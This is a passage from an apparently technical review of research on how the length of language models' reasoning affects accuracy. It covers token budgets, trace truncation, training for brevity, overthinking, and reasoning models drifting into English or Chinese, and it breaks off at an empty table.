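GPT-4o-mini lost 2.7 points on average over six tasks, including two easier ones, and used about a third of the tokens. That average includes an 8-point loss on college mathematics and a doubtful gain on GSM8K. The GSM8K baseline was 81.4%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% in free text in the study by Tam and colleagues, so the baseline may be low because of the prompt or the grading.

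The reasoning model o3-mini lost less than a point, but this is only weak evidence that reasoning models stay accurate under token budgets. It scored 96.0% even when told to answer directly, and it still used 602 tokens. These questions were too easy for a shorter trace to have much effect.

Other reasoning models respond inconsistently to stated limits. In *Plan and Budget* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model given a token budget in the prompt used 28% fewer tokens on one set of problems and 16% fewer on another. With a budget, o4-mini used 11% fewer tokens on the first set but 8% more on the second.

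Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested whether a model keeps to a stated token limit. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, on 1,000 reasoning traces and ran it on AIME 2024 five times, each with a different limit. The model stayed within the limit in only two runs, and they report that it could not count tokens reliably even when they trained it to. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps and used about the same number of tokens in total.

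### A minimum length for each problem

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested five models on 500 questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks, using 31 prompts. The prompts included "Be concise", "Only use bullet points", "Do not use proper grammar", and limits on words, letters, tokens or steps. Prompts that produced responses of similar length usually had similar accuracy, even though the text looked very different.

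Their explanation is that each question has a token complexity, the minimum number of tokens a given model needs to solve it. If τ is this minimum and t is the length of the response, the rule is

correct = 1 if t ≥ τ, and 0 if t < τ

On one MATH-500 problem, for example, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens. Across the different prompts, the model answered correctly when its response was longer than that and incorrectly when it was shorter, with two exceptions.

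Suppose ten problems have the following token complexities:

20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 120, 200, 300, 600

A uniform budget of 60 tokens per problem costs 600 tokens and solves only the first five. Now spend the same 600 tokens by giving each problem exactly what it needs, starting with the cheapest. The first eight problems need 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 80 + 120 + 200 = 600 tokens, so this adaptive budget solves eight. With an average of 150 tokens, the comparison is as follows:

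| Average budget | Total tokens | Solved with a uniform budget | Solved with an adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 5 | 8 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 7 | 10 |

The uniform budget wastes tokens by giving the easiest problem more than it needs and the hard problems too few to solve them. Solving all ten with a uniform budget would take 600 tokens per problem, or 6,000 in total, four times as many as the adaptive budget.

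Lee, Che and Peng prove that starting with the problems that need the fewest tokens is optimal when every problem counts equally. If a plan solves one problem but leaves unsolved another that needs fewer tokens, swapping them saves tokens without changing the score. But the smaller adaptive budget leaves the two hardest problems unsolved, and these may be the ones a user most needs to solve.

If the rule holds, current prompts are far from the best possible trade-off between length and accuracy. On the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o used 586 tokens on average with an ordinary prompt and 415 when told to be concise. An ideal adaptive budget would achieve the highest possible accuracy with 121, but this would require knowing each problem's token complexity in advance and making the model write exactly that many tokens.

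TALE tries to estimate each problem's token complexity, the number of tokens needed to solve it, but it did slightly worse than telling GPT-4o not to use proper grammar, and it used more tokens. Lee, Che and Peng suggest this is because models already write more on harder problems. The lengths TALE produced followed token complexity no more closely than those from the simple prompt, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.54. Having the model answer directly, checking the answer, and asking for a chain of thought only if it was wrong gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length, but this requires a perfect checker, which most applications don't have.

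The rule correctly classified 90% to 97% of results, but this is weaker evidence for a strict threshold than it appears, because Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold to fit the same 31 results it then classified. A threshold can also perfectly fit any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the effect of length.

Style also affects accuracy at a given length, especially for weaker models. On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.8% with 189 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations, but only 56.6% with 259 tokens when told to abbreviate words. Claude's poor shorthand without examples is a similar exception. It is safer to treat token complexity as depending on the model, the problem and the writing style.

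Newer results fit this looser version of the rule. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy was 99% on items that need fewer than 250 thinking tokens and 50% on those that need more than 4,000. A Qwen model that could think first stayed above 94%. Some of Jev's decline may have other causes, since items that need long reasoning are often harder in other ways too. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 needed a minimum number of tokens to work out what programs in a standard notation did. When the programs used an unconventional notation, GPT-5 did not solve the task even with a higher token limit.

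### Stopping the trace

Cutting off the output at a token limit guarantees that it stays within that limit, which asking for brevity in the prompt does not. But plain truncation can stop the model before it answers, and this caused most of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors in Fan's heavy-schema test. Muennighoff and colleagues instead use budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far.

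A generous limit can even raise accuracy slightly. With a cap of about 30,000 tokens, s1-32B scored 57.6% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 56.6% without one, because the cap forced an answer when the model was stuck in a loop. The difference is only two questions. Tight limits are more costly. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model, already trained to reason briefly, with its trace cut at different lengths:

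| Limit in tokens | Hard problems (%) | Confirmation set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 55.6 | 78.1 |
| 8,000 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| 16,000 | 69.6 | 85.3 |
| 32,000 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| None | 73.7 | 85.6 |

On the confirmation set, cutting the trace at 8,000 tokens lowers accuracy by 2 points. On the hard problems, it lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, and accuracy keeps rising up to the largest limit. The threshold rule predicts this, because hard problems are more likely than easy ones to have a token complexity above a given limit.

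The effect of a token limit also depends on what happens after a model reaches it. *System Switch* (2026) gave models 600 decisions from a video game, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per decision. Gemma 4 ran out of tokens on 199 of them and scored 50%. When it answered those 199 without reasoning, its overall score rose to 61%. It got about a third of the unfinished items right, so counting them all as reasoning failures would have made the limit look more harmful than it needed to be.

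Budget forcing can also lengthen a trace. Each time the model generates the end marker, the software replaces it with "Wait". On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised s1-32B's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rose at first, then fell as the output became repetitive.

### Skipping the thinking section

The most extreme cut removes the whole reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) inserted a finished thinking section containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model then wrote its solution. They call this method NoThinking and tested it mainly on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, using seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal proof.

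With a limit of 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% on problems from AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition, and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%. NoThinking removes the long search but leaves a worked solution in the response, so the gap does not mean that the model solves these problems better without written steps. With ordinary thinking, the model usually reaches the limit in the middle of its search and has to answer from an unfinished trace, which is less useful at such a low limit than a short, complete solution.

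NoThinking's advantage disappears with a larger token budget. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking was more accurate on a single attempt. With no limit, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens but was less accurate on the first attempt on five of the seven benchmarks. It matched ordinary thinking on the other two, which test formal proofs, and Ma and colleagues do not establish why.

NoThinking matched full thinking on every benchmark when the model was allowed enough attempts at each problem. This measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it reflects what a user would get only if something can identify the correct attempt. A proof checker can do that for formal proofs, but for most other questions the accuracy of a single attempt is more relevant.

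*AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking brings notable benefits only on challenging problems, and that skipping it can be better on simple ones. This supports deciding for each problem whether to use thinking. However, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes reason even when asked not to, and may reopen the thinking section after the software has closed it.

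### When the context shortens reasoning unasked

A reasoning model can also write a shorter trace when nobody has asked for one. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five recent models the same problems alone and in less tidy contexts. In one condition, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the prompt contained two unrelated problems. The table shows results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with accuracy in percent and the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets:

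| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | 67.8 (16,415) | 62.4 (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | 67.0 (6,252) | 52.8 (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (11,876) | 64.0 (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 (23,090) | 80.3 (19,879) | 67.0 (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29,615) | 70.8 (23,380) | 65.0 (19,630) |

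Every model wrote less and scored lower with either the Shakespeare extract or the second problem. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points with the extract and by 9.8 to 19.9 points with the second problem. In a third condition, where an unrelated question and answer came first, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 7.5 points, and Kimi's traces became slightly longer.

The amount of shortening poorly predicted the loss in accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the earlier conversation cut Gemini's reasoning by 74%, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The Shakespeare extract cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 66%, and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. In repeated runs on 30 of the olympiad problems, most of the loss occurred on the medium- and high-difficulty problems.

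The models mostly cut back on checking. With the irrelevant text in context, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens on MATH-500 to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the problem stood alone, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The traces were the same in both conditions, so the context itself made the model more likely to stop.

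The strongest prompt asking for more effort made gpt-oss-120b's traces about 14% longer both with and without the extract, so the extract still halved their length.

Shorter reasoning explains only part of the accuracy lost to irrelevant context. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant context, which largely stopped it from shortening its reasoning. After a 32,000-token conversation, it used 2,606 reasoning tokens on MATH-500, close to the 2,869 it used when the problem stood alone. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%, so the irrelevant context also made its reasoning less effective.

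The wording of useful context can also affect the length of reasoning. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrote the history of ten tasks in different styles and let a DeepSeek model continue from each version. A telegraphic history reduced later reasoning by 30%, compared with 25% for relaxed prose, and the model succeeded every time. However, the rewritten histories differed in length as well as style, and because the model never failed, the results don't show where shorter reasoning begins to fail.

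These findings complicate experiments on format and style, because instructions that impose a constraint also lengthen the prompt. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%. Rodionov and colleagues did not test formatting instructions, which, unlike that text, are relevant to the task. If a long schema has a similar effect, researchers who compare it with a short free-form prompt would wrongly blame the format for some of the accuracy lost because of the longer prompt.

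## Training models to reason briefly, and when longer reasoning hurts

Developers can train a model to write less by default or to keep to a length the user states, rather than using prompts or hard stops to shorten the reasoning of a model trained to write at length. In the best-documented experiments, this training roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered average accuracy by about 3 points at most, with larger losses on the hardest problems.

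Some researchers also argue that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy. A few experiments that directly change the length of reasoning support this claim, but much of the other evidence has a simpler explanation, which is that models write more when a question is hard or an attempt is going badly.

### Rewarding short correct traces

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several traces for the same question and a program scores each one. Training makes traces that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct trace of 10,000 tokens gets the same score as a correct trace of 1,000.

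Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a target length to each training prompt and make the reward depend on it. When the target is a maximum, the reward is

reward = correct × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, α sets how much length matters, and "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens, α is 0.0003, and the model writes three traces:

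| Trace | Length | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1,000 | 0.0003 × 1,000 + 0.5 = 0.8 | +0.47 |
| Correct and long | 3,000 | 0.0003 × (−1,000) + 0.5 = 0.2 | −0.13 |
| Wrong | 500 | 0 | −0.33 |

A brief wrong answer earns no reward. But the long correct trace scores below the average of 0.33, so training makes it less likely. If the other two traces had both been wrong, the average would have been 0.07, and training would have made the long trace more likely. Training therefore favors brevity most strongly on questions the model already answers well.

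Aggarwal and Welleck also train a version to match an exact length. Its reward is the correctness score minus α × |target − length|, with targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On hard questions, this reward can favor a wrong answer over a correct one. With α = 0.0003 and a target of 100 tokens, a correct trace of 3,900 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 3,800 = −0.14, while a wrong trace of 100 tokens scores 0.

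Other methods try to avoid penalizing correct answers on hard questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes two. ALP multiplies the length penalty by the model's success rate on the question, so the penalty is small on questions the model usually fails. DRPO compares lengths only among correct responses, so a correct response always becomes more likely, however long it is.

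The simplest method, used in *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), cuts each output off at a fixed limit and scores what remains, without a penalty term. A correct answer that comes after the limit gets no reward.

### Accuracy and length before and after

Hou and colleagues trained three reasoning models in rounds, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks, measured with a much higher limit of 32,768 tokens:

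| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8 | 57.4 | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7 | 63.2 | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 82.4 | 8,763 | 4,494 |

Accuracy fell more on hard problems than on average. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MATH-500 but by 6.3 points on AIME 2024, from 78.8% to 72.5%.

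The small gain in the first row may hide a loss from shorter reasoning, offset by the benefit of extra training. The DeepSeek model could evidently improve a great deal with more training, since DeepScaleR is the same model after further reinforcement learning and scored 65.7% before Hou and colleagues shortened its reasoning. The two models that had already been through reinforcement learning both lost accuracy after shortening.

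A model trained under a token limit can exceed that limit when it is used. After a single round of training with a 2,000-token limit, the DeepSeek model averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME problems. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still reason at length when a problem requires it.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from DeepScaleR with a length reward and a 4,000-token context. To isolate the effect of the length reward, they also trained a version with the same context but without the reward. L1 with a maximum length matched that version, and L1 with an exact length scored about 1 point lower, so the length reward had little effect on performance. They expect L1 would need training with longer contexts to match the original DeepScaleR, which had a 24,000-token context.

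L1 can also keep to a requested number of tokens, which Muennighoff and colleagues could not get s1-32B to do reliably. The average length of L1's responses was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Individual responses may miss by more, because those that are too long and those that are too short cancel out in the average.

In *Kimi k1.5*, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025) tried four ways of making a long-reasoning model reason briefly. They averaged its weights with those of a model that answers briefly, fine-tuned it on the shortest correct response from several attempts, trained it to prefer short correct responses to longer ones, and ran a second phase of reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The last method produced a model that scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. Kimi's long-reasoning model scored 77.5%,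 but the two models may not have started from the same checkpoint, so the 17-point gap may not be due entirely to shorter reasoning.

Averaging weights has the advantage of needing no further reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) refines this approach by adjusting how much of the reasoning model to keep in different parts of the network. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average response from 5,276 tokens to 2,126 and reached 48.8% accuracy, 3.2 points above the best earlier merging method. A more aggressive setting shortened responses by up to 93.1%, but accuracy fell almost to the level of the model without reasoning training.

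Some reductions in response length are less impressive than they look. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that training a model to prefer shorter responses mostly shortened its wrong ones, which were much longer to begin with, while correct responses became only 10% to 25% shorter. Other reductions may be hard to reproduce. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) trains on the shortest 8 of 16 responses to each question, but Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce its reduction in length.

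### Trained and prompted brevity at equal length

Neither *L1* nor *ThinkPrune* reports whether a reasoning model is more accurate when it is trained to be brief or when it is told to be brief, with its traces shortened to the same average length both ways. This comparison is hard to run because reasoning models often don't shorten their traces when asked.

The closest evidence compares training with cutting the model off at a token limit. Aggarwal and Welleck found that L1, their trained model, was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the original DeepScaleR with budget forcing at limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. An example from Hou and colleagues suggests why. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an untrained model spent 453 on understanding the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. After training, the model spent 166 on that stage and answered correctly. A prompt for brevity doesn't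 cut the model off, so L1's lead over a well-chosen prompt would probably be smaller.

L1 also did well against ordinary models that write short chains of thought. On four mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 47.8% with 816 tokens, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o with 840. It beat Qwen2.5-1.5B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, by 46.2% to 41.0% at similar lengths. So training on long reasoning can improve short reasoning too. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training for brevity, because L1 was also trained on 40,000 competition problems.

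Still, training may achieve something that prompt wording can't, because a trained model can change which steps it writes. Lee, Che and Peng found that very different prompts for brevity gave almost the same accuracy at the same length. The trained model L1, however, used words associated with checking and self-correction about half as often in outputs of about 500 tokens as in outputs of about 4,000. It saves tokens partly by checking less, like the models that Rodionov and colleagues distracted with irrelevant text.

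### Wasted tokens on easy questions

Reasoning models use more tokens than they need on easy questions. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first was correct and took only 39. Chen and colleagues call this overthinking. On MATH-500, the same model averaged 3.7 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

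When the models reached the right answer, their first solution already contained it in more than 92% of cases. Stopping after the first solution would still lose the correct answers that appear only in later ones. If a model scores 93% and 8% of its correct answers come from later solutions, stopping early would lower its score by about 7 points.

These results also don't show that extra tokens lower accuracy. On grade-school problems, QwQ scored 96.9% with 742 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, scored 95.6% with 166. On MATH-500, QwQ used about four times as many tokens as Llama and scored 93.0% to Llama's 75.4%. Overthinking in this sense wastes money, and Chen and colleagues removed much of it by training QwQ on its own shorter solutions. This cut tokens on MATH-500 by 48.6% without lowering accuracy.

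### How accuracy could peak at a middle length

The stronger claim is that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as a consistent finding. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a "critical length" across a variety of tasks and models.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the curve as a trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances for a mistake that ruins the later steps. They tested this with synthetic arithmetic problems, varying how many operations the model did in each step.

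A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a problem needs 24 operations. Each step has a 1% chance of a slip whatever its size, plus a chance of 0.2% times the square of the number of operations in it. If any mistake spoils the answer, accuracy is the chance that every step succeeds:

| Steps | Operations per step | Chance of error per step (%) | Accuracy (%) |
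|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8.2 | 71 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.8 | 80 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.2 | 75 |

Accuracy suffers with four steps because each one is too difficult, and with 24 because there are too many chances to make a mistake. The number of steps that gives the highest accuracy is larger for harder problems and smaller for more capable models, which can do more in each step. Wu and colleagues found both effects in experiments and proved them for a simplified mathematical model.

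*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each step as a choice among possible answers. The error grows as a power of the number of options, so several small choices can be more reliable than one large one. The theory predicts an optimal number of steps, which falls as models become more capable. If each step has too few options, however, there is no optimum and thinking increases the error. The optimum differs between problems, so AIME as a whole has no single best length.

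The weak point of the error-accumulation argument is its assumption that a mistake spoils everything after it. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves. Much of a long trace consists of checks rather than smaller steps, and extra checks can repair errors as well as introduce them. The argument explains how accuracy could peak at some trace length, but experiments are needed to show whether reasoning models' long traces are past that peak.

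### Separating length from difficulty

Comparing the accuracy of long and short traces across a whole benchmark proves very little about whether longer reasoning hurts, because question difficulty can affect both length and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly with 1,000-token traces, and 50% of hard questions correctly with 10,000-token traces. Its long traces are wrong far more often, but shortening them could make its accuracy on hard questions worse.

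Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this and found that the shortest attempt was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics. The longest was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. A developer can use this by running several attempts and keeping the one that finishes first. But shortening the long attempts wouldn't necessarily have corrected them. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is trying to recover, so the mistake could cause both the length and the wrong answer.

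To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the reasoning length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of comparison on tasks they designed to make long reasoning fail. In one setup, they asked the model for more or less thinking. In the other, they let the model choose how long to think, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

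In one task, Gema and colleagues described an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to think more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With Python code as the distraction, it fell to about 80%. Its reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. Asking for more thinking also changes the prompt, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop.

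Other declines appeared only when the models chose their own length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but asking it to think more did not produce that pattern. On logic puzzles, models also did worse in their longer attempts, but asking them to think more improved their results or made no clear difference. The difference between the two setups suggests that the models wrote more when they were already struggling, although Gema and colleagues describe the puzzle results as evidence that extended reasoning degrades deduction.

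They also found no such decline on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that long reasoning can lower accuracy on questions with tempting distractions, but not that it usually does.

Nohara and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with varying strengths of length penalty, producing versions that ranged from brief to very long-winded. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. The largest of the three models, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with more than 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the version with no penalty did as well as or slightly better than the best penalized one.

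Their most useful finding concerns the most common answer over many attempts, which kept becoming more accurate as traces grew longer, even where the accuracy of a single attempt had stopped rising or had fallen. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions:

| Version | Right answers to question 1 | Right answers to question 2 | Accuracy of one attempt (%) | Questions where the most common answer is right |
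|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10, with the same wrong answer 6 times | 65 | 1 of 2 |
| Long | 6 of 10, with scattered errors | 5 of 10, with scattered errors | 55 | 2 of 2 |

The long version does worse when a user asks once, but better when the user asks several times and takes the most common answer. Nohara and colleagues found this combination in real models, where longer reasoning improved the typical answer but made individual attempts vary more.

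Truncation might explain part of the effect. Training allowed at most about 16,000 tokens, and a version that averages more than 12,000 probably reaches that limit often. If testing used a similar limit, unfinished attempts would lower the accuracy of single attempts but leave the most common answer mostly unchanged. All three models are also small, so the peak for a much larger model could be at a different length.

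### Matching length to difficulty

If the best length differs between questions, a uniform penalty is too crude. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adjusts the reward for each question using the model's own responses. During training, it sorts the responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward favours longer responses if the longer half is more accurate, shorter ones if the shorter half is, and neither if there is no clear difference. Like all comparisons between natural attempts, this one is confounded, since some responses are long because they went wrong.

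Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, use the original model's success rate instead. A correct answer earns a bonus for efficiency, which shrinks as the trace grows:

bonus factor = exp(−α × length / τ)

Here α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on the question, and τ is the average length of its attempts. If the original model always solves a question, a trace of average length gets a factor of 0.41, and one twice as long gets 0.17. If it solves the question 10% of the time, the factors are 0.91 and 0.84, so extra length lowers the factor only slightly. A correct answer without a thinking section always gets the full bonus.

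Shim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way and compared it with several others built on the same family. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts was correct, on GSM-Plus (grade-school mathematics) and AIME 2024:

| Model | GSM-Plus (%) | GSM-Plus tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 590 | 46.0 | 14,195 |
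| ThinkPrune | 81.8 | 609 | 46.0 | 6,236 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6 | 716 | 44.7 | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 85.7 | 1,052 | 56.0 | 10,236 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4 | 1,358 | 58.0 | 8,473 |

When2Think scored 10 points higher on AIME than the original model and used 27.9% fewer tokens. On the easy problems it used 78% more tokens, although a method meant to reduce overthinking should use fewer. Its accuracy on those problems also rose by 6.3 points, so the original model may have been writing too little.

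DeepScaleR is the more informative comparison because it was trained on the same problems without When2Think's length-sensitive reward. DeepScaleR scored slightly higher than When2Think on AIME with fewer tokens, so most of When2Think's gain over the original could come from additional reinforcement learning. When2Think's clearest advantage over DeepScaleR is on GSM-Plus, where it was about as accurate with 23% fewer tokens. ThinkPrune and AdaptThink cut token use far more on AIME and stayed close to the original's accuracy, but they scored at least 10 points below DeepScaleR.

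### Budgets, effort levels and thinking modes

Some developers train length control into the models they release. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver used L1's two rewards for its reasoning model. Each training prompt included a length limit of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps to match that length, then for about 100 steps to finish below it where possible.

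OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of an exact length. Gema and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 at low, medium and high effort on their counting questions. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the distractions were mathematical. When they were Python code, o3's accuracy rose with effort, while Claude Opus 4 got worse with more thinking. These are 2025 models answering questions designed to mislead them, so the results are a poor guide to how effort settings affect ordinary work on late-2026 models. A developer choosing a level for a current model would need to measure accuracy and token use on the intended task.

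Hybrid models have one mode that writes a reasoning trace and one that answers without it. Researchers have reported large accuracy gains from training the no-thinking mode, so it seems possible to get better answers with little extra computation. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) asked whether this training improves direct answers or brings back the reasoning that the mode was supposed to omit.

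They recorded the internal activity of three models in thinking and no-thinking modes and used the average difference as a direction from not thinking to thinking. They then shifted the original models' activity along this direction while the models answered in no-thinking mode. Without any training, this produced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained versions on 120 competition problems. These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best of five shift strengths.

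When Liu and Honavar reversed the shift that training had produced, the models lost between 42% and 79% of their gains. Their text also became more repetitive, so some of the loss could be due to general damage. Two results count against that explanation. Pushing the models in a random direction changed accuracy very little, and reversing the shift improved two models that training had made less accurate by moving them away from thinking.

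The trained models' visible answers also contained more of the phrases typical of a reasoning trace, so a better score in no-thinking mode can come from reasoning that has moved into the answer, where the user is still charged for it. Reporting total tokens, including those in the answer, would show how much of the token saving remains.

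## Requiring a particular language

Reasoning models often think in English or Chinese even when the question and the answer are in another language. Users who can't read the reasoning can't check it, so a developer may want to require the model to reason in the user's language. In 2025, researchers who forced existing models to switch languages found that accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 15 points. In 2026, several groups trained small models to reason in other languages with much smaller losses in accuracy, although accuracy still fell on hard mathematics and in some languages.

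### Why models drift to English or Chinese

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen et al., 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models in eleven languages. One was R1-Distill-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger R1. When told to think in French about AIME problems written in French, it thought in English 97% of the time. When told to think in Japanese about problems written in Japanese, it produced about 80% of its traces in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. English and Chinese are the two most common languages in DeepSeek's training data.

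A small amount of English training is enough to cause the drift. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) studied Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 models, which are Qwen models trained further on 1,000 English reasoning traces. The original Qwen models answer in the language of the question. After the further training, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the models' traces were entirely in English for each of the four question languages examined. Most of the other sentences quoted a phrase from the question and then interpreted it in English.

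Reinforcement learning can strengthen the preference. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favors whichever language produces more correct answers. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), the share of words in the question's language rose briefly during training, then fell abruptly as the traces switched to English, and accuracy jumped at the same time.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared related models on Chinese versions of MATH-500. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched between Chinese and English on 8.8% of the problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, did so on 77.4%. However, the two models also differ in other training, and a later version of QwQ switched on only 29.2%. Better evidence comes from another model's checkpoints during reinforcement learning, which mixed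 languages more as training went on. That model's mixed responses also scored higher than its unmixed responses to the same question.

The preference also appears in the models' internal activity. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model logic puzzles in Hindi and estimated the most likely token at each layer. These tokens were mostly in the Latin alphabet until the last few layers, where Hindi script appeared. On harder puzzles, Latin letters became more common both in these estimates and in the trace.

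### Four ways to set the language

Prompt instructions are the least reliable way to force a model to reason in a particular language. Yong and colleagues translated a system prompt that told s1-32B to think and answer only in the question's language. For high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, 71% of the model's tokens were in the requested language, compared with only 6% for Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

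A fixed opening for the trace works better, because the model tends to continue in the language of the opening. Qi and colleagues used a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the name of the language. Yong and colleagues combined a similar opening with a translated "Wait" at the end of the trace, which raised compliance to 99% in high-resource languages and 91% in the other four. Customers of closed models usually can't use this method because they don't control the start of the trace.

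The decoder can also mask every token written in an unwanted script. A mask can keep Latin letters out of a trace, for example, but it can't easily separate French from English, because the two languages share many tokens.

Finally, a developer can train the model on traces in the target language, reward it for using that language, or do both.

### What a fixed opening costs

Qi and colleagues compared an ordinary instruction with their fixed opening. The match rate is the percentage of traces in the requested language. The table shows averages across languages for their two largest models, R1-Distill-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B. MGSM contains 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K, each in several languages.

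| Model and test | Match rate with instruction (%) | Match rate with opening (%) | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Accuracy with opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
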